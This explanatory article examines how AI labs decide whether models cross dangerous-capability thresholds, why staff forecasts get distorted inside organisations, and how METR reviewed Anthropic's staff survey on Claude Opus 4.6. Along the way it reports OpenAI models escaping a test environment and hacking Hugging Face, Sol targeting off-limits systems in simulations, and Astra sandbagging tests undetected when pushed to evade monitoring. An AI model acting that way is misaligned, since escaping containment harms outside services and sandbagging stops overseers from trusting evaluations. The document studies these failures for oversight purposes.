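# Rewarding Accurate Forecasts Inside AI Labs

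## How AI labs decide whether a model is dangerous and whether to release it

The companies that train the most capable AI models rely on their own employees to judge how dangerous those models are. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, staff run the tests, interpret the results, write up the risks and advise the executives who decide whether to release the model. Forecasting researchers have developed ways to improve such judgements. They ask people for probabilities, score the answers once the outcomes are known, and give more weight to the people who score well. Rewarding accurate forecasts inside an AI lab means applying these methods to the lab's own staff, on questions the lab already has to answer.

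Each of the three labs publishes a safety policy built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the lab promises stronger safeguards or further action. The thresholds cover a few severe risks, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that can do the work of the lab's own researchers. The labs began writing these policies voluntarily. California and the European Union have since introduced legal requirements, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets them, while keeping its older policy as the foundation.

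### Capability calls, timeline forecasts and release decisions

A capability call is a lab's decision about whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model the company had judged to have reached that threshold.

A release decision determines who gets a model, when, and with what restrictions. OpenAI released Astra two days after that announcement. It limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

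A timeline forecast predicts when models will be able to do something. OpenAI made one almost in passing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), where it expected models to "soon drive most security work".

Judgements about capabilities, timelines and release go wrong in different ways. Whether Astra can break into a well-defended system has a right answer, even if nobody can find it by looking inside the model. A timeline forecast can be checked once enough time has passed. A release decision also depends on how much risk people think the benefits justify, so two colleagues who agree on every probability can still disagree about release. Better forecasting would help them estimate the probabilities, but not decide how much risk to accept.

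In practice, judgements about capabilities and timelines overlap. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the company counts it as met if staff "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress. Since an expected doubling is enough, staff may have to forecast a timeline to decide whether a model has the capability.

### Forecast, resolution and calibration

OpenAI's remark about security work is a prediction, but nobody could ever mark it right or wrong because it doesn't give a date for "soon" or a way to measure "most". Forecasting researchers use "forecast" to mean a stated probability (or a range of values) for something that people can later check. For example, an employee might give a 70% chance that, in December 2027, AI models will write more than half of the security fixes that OpenAI merges into its code.

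Resolution means settling the question by a rule that everyone agreed on in advance. Here the rule would have to specify which code repositories to include, what qualifies as a security fix, and who does the counting. These details matter because people who can choose the rule afterwards can usually find one under which they were right.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose an employee gives a 20% probability to each of fifty events. She is well calibrated at that level if about ten of them happen, but has badly underestimated the risks if twenty-five do. A single event can't show whether she is well calibrated, because something she put at 20% may well happen even if she made no mistake. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated,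 but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Staff can turn many judgments about a model's capabilities into forecasts. For example, instead of claiming that "this model can attack hardened systems," they can estimate the probability that a named outside team, given the model for 90 days, will produce a working attack on a fully updated version of a named browser. This question is narrower than the original claim, but it has a definite answer.

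### One model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The current version, introduced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, sets two capability thresholds for each tracked danger. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

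For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. "Hardened" roughly means well defended.

OpenAI at first concluded only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It reached that conclusion on the night of August 6, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests, and reported it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On that basis, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

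In July, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, its first pause over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It restarted its largest held-back training run on August 28.

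By September 1 OpenAI had stopped hedging. Much of the evidence is in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorised the material. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but got in through a different historical flaw that it recalled. Staff therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

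OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra compromised a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

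It is debatable whether this amounts to the "many" hardened systems in the definition, since OpenAI's experts had shown two. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with Sol's 34, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader of the definition could have argued that Astra fell short, but OpenAI took the cautious reading and accepted the extra safeguards that came with it. A company in a greater hurry could have used the same results to support a different announcement.

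The release decision depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical threshold. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This also matters for judging capabilities, since a test can only rule out an ability if the model performs as well as it can.

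Staff compiled the case for Astra's safeguards in an internal report. The report went to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company that can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

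### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

It is less clear who now prepares the assessments that reach the Safety Advisory Group. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI gave the job to a dedicated Preparedness team, whose duties included research, evaluations and "forecasting of risks", and which reported regularly to the group. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July. Other outlets repeated the story (e.g. Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

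An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, telling the technology news site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial on August 18 to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point. In both accounts, senior people handle the work by subject. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. The assessments have continued, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a full section on them.

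There is a reasonable case for spreading the work across teams. TNW noted that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may see more. But spreading the work out also makes responsibility harder to trace, and evaluating OpenAI's judgments about model capabilities requires knowing who made them.

### The same decision at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

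Anthropic would have used a different procedure for Astra. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds, none specifically for cyberattacks. They cover helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, substituting for the rare experts needed to make new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

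Anthropic's staff rely heavily on judgment to decide whether its models have reached the threshold for automated research. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also treats the threshold as met if staff observe or expect as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference. No benchmark score can establish either condition, and Anthropic has used a survey of its own staff as part of the evidence.

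Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining its reasoning about how much risk its models pose. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Internal subject experts assess the risk and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise. The draft and the internal criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

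The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism afterwards. The policy ordinarily gives neither of them a veto. But both must approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends in large part on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create, which Anthropic calls marginal risk. The policy also provides for outside review in some circumstances and lets staff report confidentially if they think the company has broken its own rules.

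Google DeepMind follows its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, the thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and staff run "early warning" tests to detect when a model is approaching one. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, a written argument that its risks are acceptably low, before an external launch. Internal governance councils review the company's response. The company makes the final decision itself, as do the other two labs.

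### What happens when models pass every test

Labs like to use tests to rule out dangers. If a model cannot complete an easy part of an attack, it presumably cannot complete the whole attack, and staff don't need to debate whether it could. This works as long as models fail the test. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

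A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. To update on a pass, multiply the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after a pass = odds before × (99% ÷ 10%)

The odds before the test are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio for a pass is 9.9, so a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to about 71%. A failure would lower it to about 0.3%, which nearly rules the ability out. Suppose general progress then lets harmless models pass 95% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.04, and a pass raises the probability only from 20% to 21%. A failure would still be informative, but failures are now rare. A pass leaves staff's beliefs almost unchanged, yet including it in the report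 makes those beliefs look better supported than they are.

A new benchmark can already be too easy to measure much further progress when it first appears in a system card. For the Astra system card, OpenAI added SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code. The designers drew the problems from 19 privately developed programs so that no model could have seen them in training. Sol solved 68.7% of the problems within four attempts, and Astra solved 99.2%.

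Some tests still leave room for models to improve. OpenAI keeps a set of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the threshold that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability in AI self-improvement. While a model scores below that threshold, staff have a fairly firm reason to conclude that it lacks High capability. Once a model passes it, they will have to decide what the score means.

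Anthropic reached this point earlier. In a February entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as though the threshold might have been crossed. OpenAI similarly tightened security after its first results on Astra, before it had reached a conclusion.

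That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's current policy calls for "a strong argument" that risks are low at each threshold and does not specify in advance which tests will count. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may therefore differ greatly from another's. Two employees of the same developer may also disagree greatly, and the outcome may then depend on which of them argues better.

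### No probabilities and no scores

None of the three policies requires staff to state a numerical probability when they judge a model's capabilities or advise on a release, and none sets up a way to score past judgments against what later happened.

Anthropic comes closest. When it introduced risk reports in February 2026, it described them as reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Under the policy, the reports should assess the risk from each threat and the overall level of risk, but neither has to be given as a number. Anthropic also grades its progress on published safety goals, and it revisits decisions to use new models internally between reports to see whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. About once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive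 outcomes", so a team that followed every step could pass even if it was wrong about the model.

OpenAI stated its judgements about Astra in words rather than probabilities. In August it said it could not rule out Critical capability, and in September it said it believed Astra met the threshold. Someone who put the chance at 3% and someone who put it at 60% could both have signed the August statement. If staff had each written down on August 7 the probability that OpenAI would confirm the Critical rating by the end of September, the September 1 announcement would have resolved the question, and the company would have learned something about whose judgement to trust next time. The question would have been imperfect because staff would partly have been predicting their own colleagues' decision. Asking whether an outside team's attack on a named target would succeed would avoid that problem.

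An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin in its tests large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of its models. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that it had relied on observation and "rough predictions" instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly, but said that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in future.

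## Why persuasive forecasts win inside organisations

Even when nobody scores an employee's forecasts, her manager forms an opinion of them, and that opinion affects her pay, her promotion and whether anyone asks her for another forecast. Economists have theories of why sensible people who aren't especially dishonest report forecasts that differ from what they believe in this position. Their rewards depend on how a forecast looks when they deliver it, often long before anyone can check it.

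### Agreeing with the boss

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) is the classic account. The economist Robin Hanson explains its logic in *Why Yes Men*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. A manager has a rough estimate of some number and asks a worker for a better one, which takes effort he can't observe. If the truth will never come out, he can only check her work against his own estimate. A careful worker will usually land nearer the truth than one who guessed, and therefore nearer his estimate too, so he pays her more the closer her answer is to his.

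When a worker has some idea of what her manager thinks, she can earn the bonus by predicting his opinion instead of the number, so she shifts her report towards what he thinks. The manager wants the truth and would pay for it if he could recognise it, so vanity isn't the cause.

Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up performance pay, because losing effort can do less harm than losing honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can secure both. A performance review based on a manager's general impression is very different from such a contract. Competition for promotion may make dishonesty worse. Cummins and Nyman (2013) found that contests in which the firm rewards employees by rank can produce yes-men who agree too much with preconceived notions. Individual contracts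 reduced the problem.

Bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious, which Hanson thought Prendergast's theory failed to explain. In the theory, a manager should hide his opinion until the reports are in, because a worker who knows it has no reason to investigate. Hanson's explanation is that these managers have bosses too, who think less of a manager whose own staff disagree with him.

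Silence can also waste effort, because a worker who doesn't know what the manager has found may repeat the manager's work. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, concluded that a manager should share what he knows when it saves the worker a lot of effort, but may do better to conceal it when it saves little. At a lab, a manager could share his test results and keep his conclusion to himself until the workers' reports come in.

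Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only a worker knows how good her information is, she may defy her boss to look capable, rather than agree with him. This seems plausible in an AI lab, where many researchers are ambitious.

### An analyst at 30% and a boss at 5%

Suppose an analyst believes there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a capability threshold, after allowing for anything her boss may know that she doesn't. She knows that he puts the chance at 5%.

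She loses some approval if her report is far from the boss's view, and some self-respect if it is far from her own. Let both losses grow with the square of the distance, and let *w* be the share of her concern that goes to approval. The report that costs her least is a weighted average:

report = *w* × 5% + (1 − *w*) × 30%

If she cares only about honesty, she reports 30%. If *w* is 0.8, she reports 10%. If her pay depends entirely on the boss's approval, *w* is 1 and she reports 5%. If the lab has a rule to tighten safeguards at 20%, shading her forecast to 10% or 5% changes the decision.

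A boss who knows that *w* is 0.8 can undo the damage by running the formula backwards:

belief = (10% − 0.8 × 5%) ÷ 0.2 = 30%

In practice he has to guess how much she wants to please him. If *w* could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, a report of 10% fits any belief from 17.5% to 55%. If *w* is 1, he learns nothing, because she would have said 5% whatever she believed. If he doesn't realise this, he treats her 5% as a second opinion that confirms his own. If four more analysts reason as she did, he thinks five people have confirmed his view.

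### Safer to be wrong in company

Colleagues can have the same effect as a boss. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed why managers who care about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011), give the key assumption that smart managers all see a piece of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. Two smart managers therefore tend to agree, so agreement makes both look smart, and they share the blame if they turn out to be wrong.

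A made-up example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Half of a lab's analysts are able, and all the able ones see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. The others are each tossing a coin. Two analysts say in turn whether a model has crossed a threshold. Managers take both reports at face value, later learn the truth, and work out how likely it is that the second analyst is able:

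| Second analyst's report | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with a colleague helps an analyst's reputation whether she turns out to be right or wrong, and it helps far more when she is wrong. If she cares only about looking competent, she should not contradict him unless she is at least 88% sure that he is mistaken. If she is 80% sure, she keeps quiet and the lab never hears her evidence.

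Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that, except in degenerate cases, managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model would herd even if the able ones didn't see the same evidence.

### Looking well informed

Forecasters may distort their forecasts even when they have no boss to please and no colleague to copy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analysed forecasters who want the market to believe they have good private information, and found that honest reporting is not the best way to achieve this.

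Suppose everyone at a lab expects a new model to score 40% on a benchmark, but one analyst's private tests point to 60%. She considers the shared expectation and her tests equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 50%. Colleagues who assume she is honest can work out from this that her tests pointed to 60%. But she expects the model to score about 50%, which would make her tests look ten points off. She would seem better informed if colleagues thought her tests had pointed to 50%. She therefore forecasts 45%, as an honest analyst whose tests pointed to 50% would.

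The forecaster's colleagues eventually notice and stop taking her number literally. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), she can still credibly tell them the direction of her private information, but not how strong it is. The paper mentions a report in *The Economist* that a sample of London dustmen had done surprisingly well at forecasting the economy, and suggests that the dustmen had no forecasting reputation to worry about.

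If the evaluators commit in advance to judging her only by the size of her error, the distortion disappears and she does best to forecast 50%. A prize for the closest forecast pushes her the other way, to about 52% in this example, because fewer rivals share the prize when the result is far from what everyone expected.

Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, since better information justifies bolder forecasts. The empirical studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found that professionals' high forecasts tended to be too high, which fits exaggeration better than caution. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that all its staff shift their forecasts towards the consensus.

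### How much a report can convey when interests differ

An analyst may also want to influence the decision itself. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what is now called cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener can't verify. They found that a speaker who wants a different decision from the listener reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the listener can expect to learn more when their interests are closer.

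Suppose a safety analyst wants her boss to act as if the risk were five percentage points higher than she believes it is. The boss initially considers every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely, and both dislike a wrong decision in proportion to the square of the error. Her reports can then distinguish at most three levels of risk: "low" for below about 13%, "medium" for about 13% to 47%, and "high" for above that.

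Exact figures can't remain credible. An analyst who believed the risk was 30% would say 35%, the boss would learn to subtract five points, and she would learn to add ten. Broad ranges remain credible because she can exaggerate only by reporting the next range up. If she said "high", the boss would act as if the risk were about 73%, which is much further from the 35% she wants him to act on than the 30% he infers from "medium".

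If a forecaster wants her boss to act as if the risk were ten points higher than she believes it is, she can credibly give only two distinct reports. At 25 points, no report is informative and the boss should ignore her. OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra was about as coarse as these reports, though ordinary caution explains that as well as a wish to influence the reader does.

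### Confidence and accuracy

These theories mostly assume that listeners make sensible inferences, but real listeners are also swayed by how sure a speaker sounds. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people, most of them students, to guess strangers' weights from five photographs. Each got advice from a fictional adviser who sounded either very sure or quite unsure. The researchers made the adviser's confidence unrelated to accuracy.

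Among participants who learned after each photograph how good the advice had been, accuracy determined how far they followed an adviser, and confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest credibility ratings. Participants who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate but only 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's, regardless of accuracy.

A third group could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they were playing for. They did so only about a fifth of the time, and least often when their adviser was confident, even though the confident advisers most needed checking. Of the people with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

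Feedback on accuracy may not always stop people from favouring confident advisers. Moore found that people preferred confident advisers enough to forgive a poor track record, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in *Being An Expert Doesn't Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011). He argued that competition between advisers could drive them to exaggerate more and more.

It often makes sense to trust confident people. *The persuasive power of knowledge* (2018) describes experiments in which two partners both wanted the right answer but only one had good information. In the first experiment, on identifying faces, the informed partner tended to be more confident, which made them more persuasive. Trusting confident people fails when they gain by sounding surer than they are.

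For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. Experts who explained the world through one big idea forecast less accurately than those who drew on many ideas and often qualified their claims. The experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than the obscure ones. This is a correlation, so media attention may cause overconfidence as well as result from it.

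A lab that never scores its staff's forecasts is much like the participants without feedback. The comparison has limits, because colleagues at a lab know each other for years and can question each other's reasoning, while the students had only a number and a stranger's confidence. But an executive with an hour to read a risk assessment may not have much more to go on than the students did.

### Which way the incentives push at a lab

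Several incentives at an AI lab favour low estimates of risk. Many employees hold equity, so a rating that delays a product can cost them money. For a single analyst, social pressure is probably stronger than the financial incentive, because dozens of colleagues have been working towards a launch date that her rating would delay. Similar schedule pressure preceded the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

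When a competitor already sells a similar model, people at a lab can also argue that holding theirs back protects nobody. This sounds like safety reasoning and can be correct, but everyone at the lab who wants to launch has a reason to find it convincing. Anthropic requires extra approvals for decisions that rely on this kind of argument about marginal risk, which is a sensible precaution.

False alarms are also easier to notice than useful warnings. If the analyst says 30%, the company spends a month on extra safeguards, and nothing bad happens, her colleagues will remember the month of extra work but won't see the attack it may have prevented.

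Safety staff have reasons to lean the other way, towards predicting danger. Their budget, headcount and computing time depend on executives believing there is something to worry about. A biosecurity expert who reports year after year that the models can't help anyone make a weapon is, in effect, arguing for a smaller biosecurity team. She would also suffer more for missing a real danger than for raising a false alarm, because spotting dangers is her job. She need not be acting in bad faith, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply for her job.

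A company may also want high estimates, because announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release signals to investors and customers that it is powerful. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra could be read that way. But OpenAI also restricted its own work with Astra and the public's access to it, which a company that only wanted to boast would not have done. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on cheap talk uses job applicants to illustrate the general point. All of them will claim to be good employees, so an employer may need to see an applicant give something up before believing the claim. Restricting access is a smaller sacrifice than it looks, though, if it makes the product more desirable.

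Outsiders don't know how far pay or launch dates shift risk estimates inside AI labs, and the labs may not know either. If product staff say 5% and safety staff say 50%, averaging the two doesn't solve the problem, because the result of 27.5% depends on how far each group chose to slant its estimate.

### When paid partisans find more

An organisation may do better to use the two camps' biases than to try to remove them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that a decision maker can learn more from two partisans than from one neutral investigator. The argument concerns the search for evidence, which takes effort that the decision maker can't see.

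Suppose a lab wants someone to look for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold and for evidence that it hasn't. Each search costs $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The lab can tie bonuses only to its final decision. Evidence on only one side changes that decision, but if both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the lab does what it would have done with no evidence.

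This gives a neutral investigator little reason to do both searches, because evidence from the second may cancel out evidence from the first and lose her the bonus. To get her to do both, the lab must offer $125,000 whenever the evidence changes its decision. It would pay $60,000 on average for $20,000 worth of effort. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough.

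Two advocates are much cheaper. The lab promises each about $42,000 if her side prevails and pays $20,000 on average in total, which exactly covers the cost of their effort. An advocate never risks undermining her own case by searching harder. She may hide evidence that hurts it, but her opponent has a strong incentive to look for that evidence. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward information as well as the decision, and again finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

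The argument works best when the evidence is hard, meaning that an advocate can conceal it but not invent it. This is true of many judgements about capabilities. In a dispute over Astra, one advocate could have demonstrated its successful attacks, and the other could have pointed to the challenges it failed. The argument applies less well to timeline forecasts, because there is little to demonstrate and the more fluent speaker may win.

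Both advocates also need the same access to the model, the test logs and the computing power. At a lab, the people who want to launch usually have more access to all three. And the judge has to be open to either answer, which is hard for executives who hold equity and have promised a launch date.

Even a well-run contest of this kind produces evidence and not probabilities. An advocate who says 50% is arguing for her side, so the lab should get its forecast from somebody who gains nothing from either decision. The lab can still record how the advocates' claims turn out. *A Theory of Advocates* argues that when a biased adviser is consulted on a series of decisions, the decision maker learns how accurate the adviser is, which gives the adviser some reason to avoid self-serving advice.

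## How Anthropic used staff opinion to judge whether AI was speeding up its research

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic's tests were no longer conclusive, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Anthropic and an outside evaluator have published a good deal about that decision and the judgements that followed over the next nine months, making Anthropic's use of staff opinion the best documented of any AI lab's.

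### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

A model would cross the threshold in force at the time if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company would then have to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the tests the company built to rule this ability out. In one, the model had to make low-level code run faster. It achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of supporting tools, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. On a set of small research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. The model still failed a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but it passed so many that Anthropic no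 longer considered the results useful for ruling the ability out.

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, but this time it deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure work. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to the tools around the model. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

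Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

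Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected only that a model beyond the threshold would get "many" of them, from most or all parts of the company, so it was unclear whether five out of 16 would have qualified.

Anthropic also had evidence besides the survey. Staff commented that the model had enough raw power for the job but lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of things in large codebases. Anthropic's records of how employees used the model also included many real tasks it had failed that a junior researcher would have found easy. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

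Anthropic called the argument more tenuous than for any earlier model and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It wrote its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model. If the 16 employees were wrong, Anthropic would at least have the report the threshold required.

### METR's review of the survey

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined the argument after Anthropic repeated it in its February risk report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found problems with almost every stage of the survey.

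The first was the framing. Anthropic told employees at the top of the questionnaire that their answers were a main input to the decision about the threshold. The key question appeared in a table under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees saw Anthropic's opinion before they answered. METR thought this might nudge people towards understating what the model could do, though it rated the problem as minor. In Prendergast's theory of yes-men, a manager who wants honest reports keeps his own opinion to himself until he has received them.

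METR considered the choice of answers a more serious problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. The risk report concluded that the risk was very low, but the unanimous answer from all 16 employees could show at most that they thought replacement within three months was less likely than not. METR suggested adding an option for "very unlikely", at under 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

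METR also thought that 16 people were too few, though it treated this as another minor problem. By a rough calculation, even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, five positive answers would have been compatible with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of all technical staff holding that view. Asking more people would narrow the range and make Anthropic surer of what its staff believed, but the staff could still all be wrong.

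Anthropic followed up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk, which biases the result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of the 16 really think replacement is likely, and everyone has a 15% chance of misreading the question and ticking the opposite answer. On average, 3.4 of the four will tick "likely", and so will 1.8 of the other twelve, giving about five positive answers. Talking to those five corrects the 1.8 mistakes. But Anthropic doesn't contact the 0.6 people who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so the final count is 3.4 instead of four.

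That bias is small, but it grows if the conversations also change people's minds, as some of these did. Some of the five became more pessimistic when Anthropic gave them a reason to reconsider, and some of the other eleven might have become more optimistic if given one too. METR pointed out that employees may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries.

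One of the five never said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person's reply as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected and prepared a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the risk report.

| Answer | At first | Anthropic's summary | METR's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (under 50%) | 11 | 16 | 15 |
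| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One missing answer makes little difference to the conclusion. But Anthropic's summary used the word "none", so anyone who read only the risk report would have thought the staff were unanimous.

METR's broadest criticism was that Anthropic had surveyed staff about the wrong danger. AI could make research progress dangerously fast without fully replacing any researcher, for example if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic's current policy covers this possibility, because doubling the rate of progress is now enough to meet its threshold.

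METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. But METR thought a reader with only the evidence in the original risk report should probably have rejected the conclusion. Anthropic got the right answer here, but that is weak evidence that the same method would work on a model closer to the threshold.

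Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review under the pilot arrangement, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, citing its own experience with randomised trials. Better wording and more respondents would therefore not have resolved all of its concerns.

In the best known of these, in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, it randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without.

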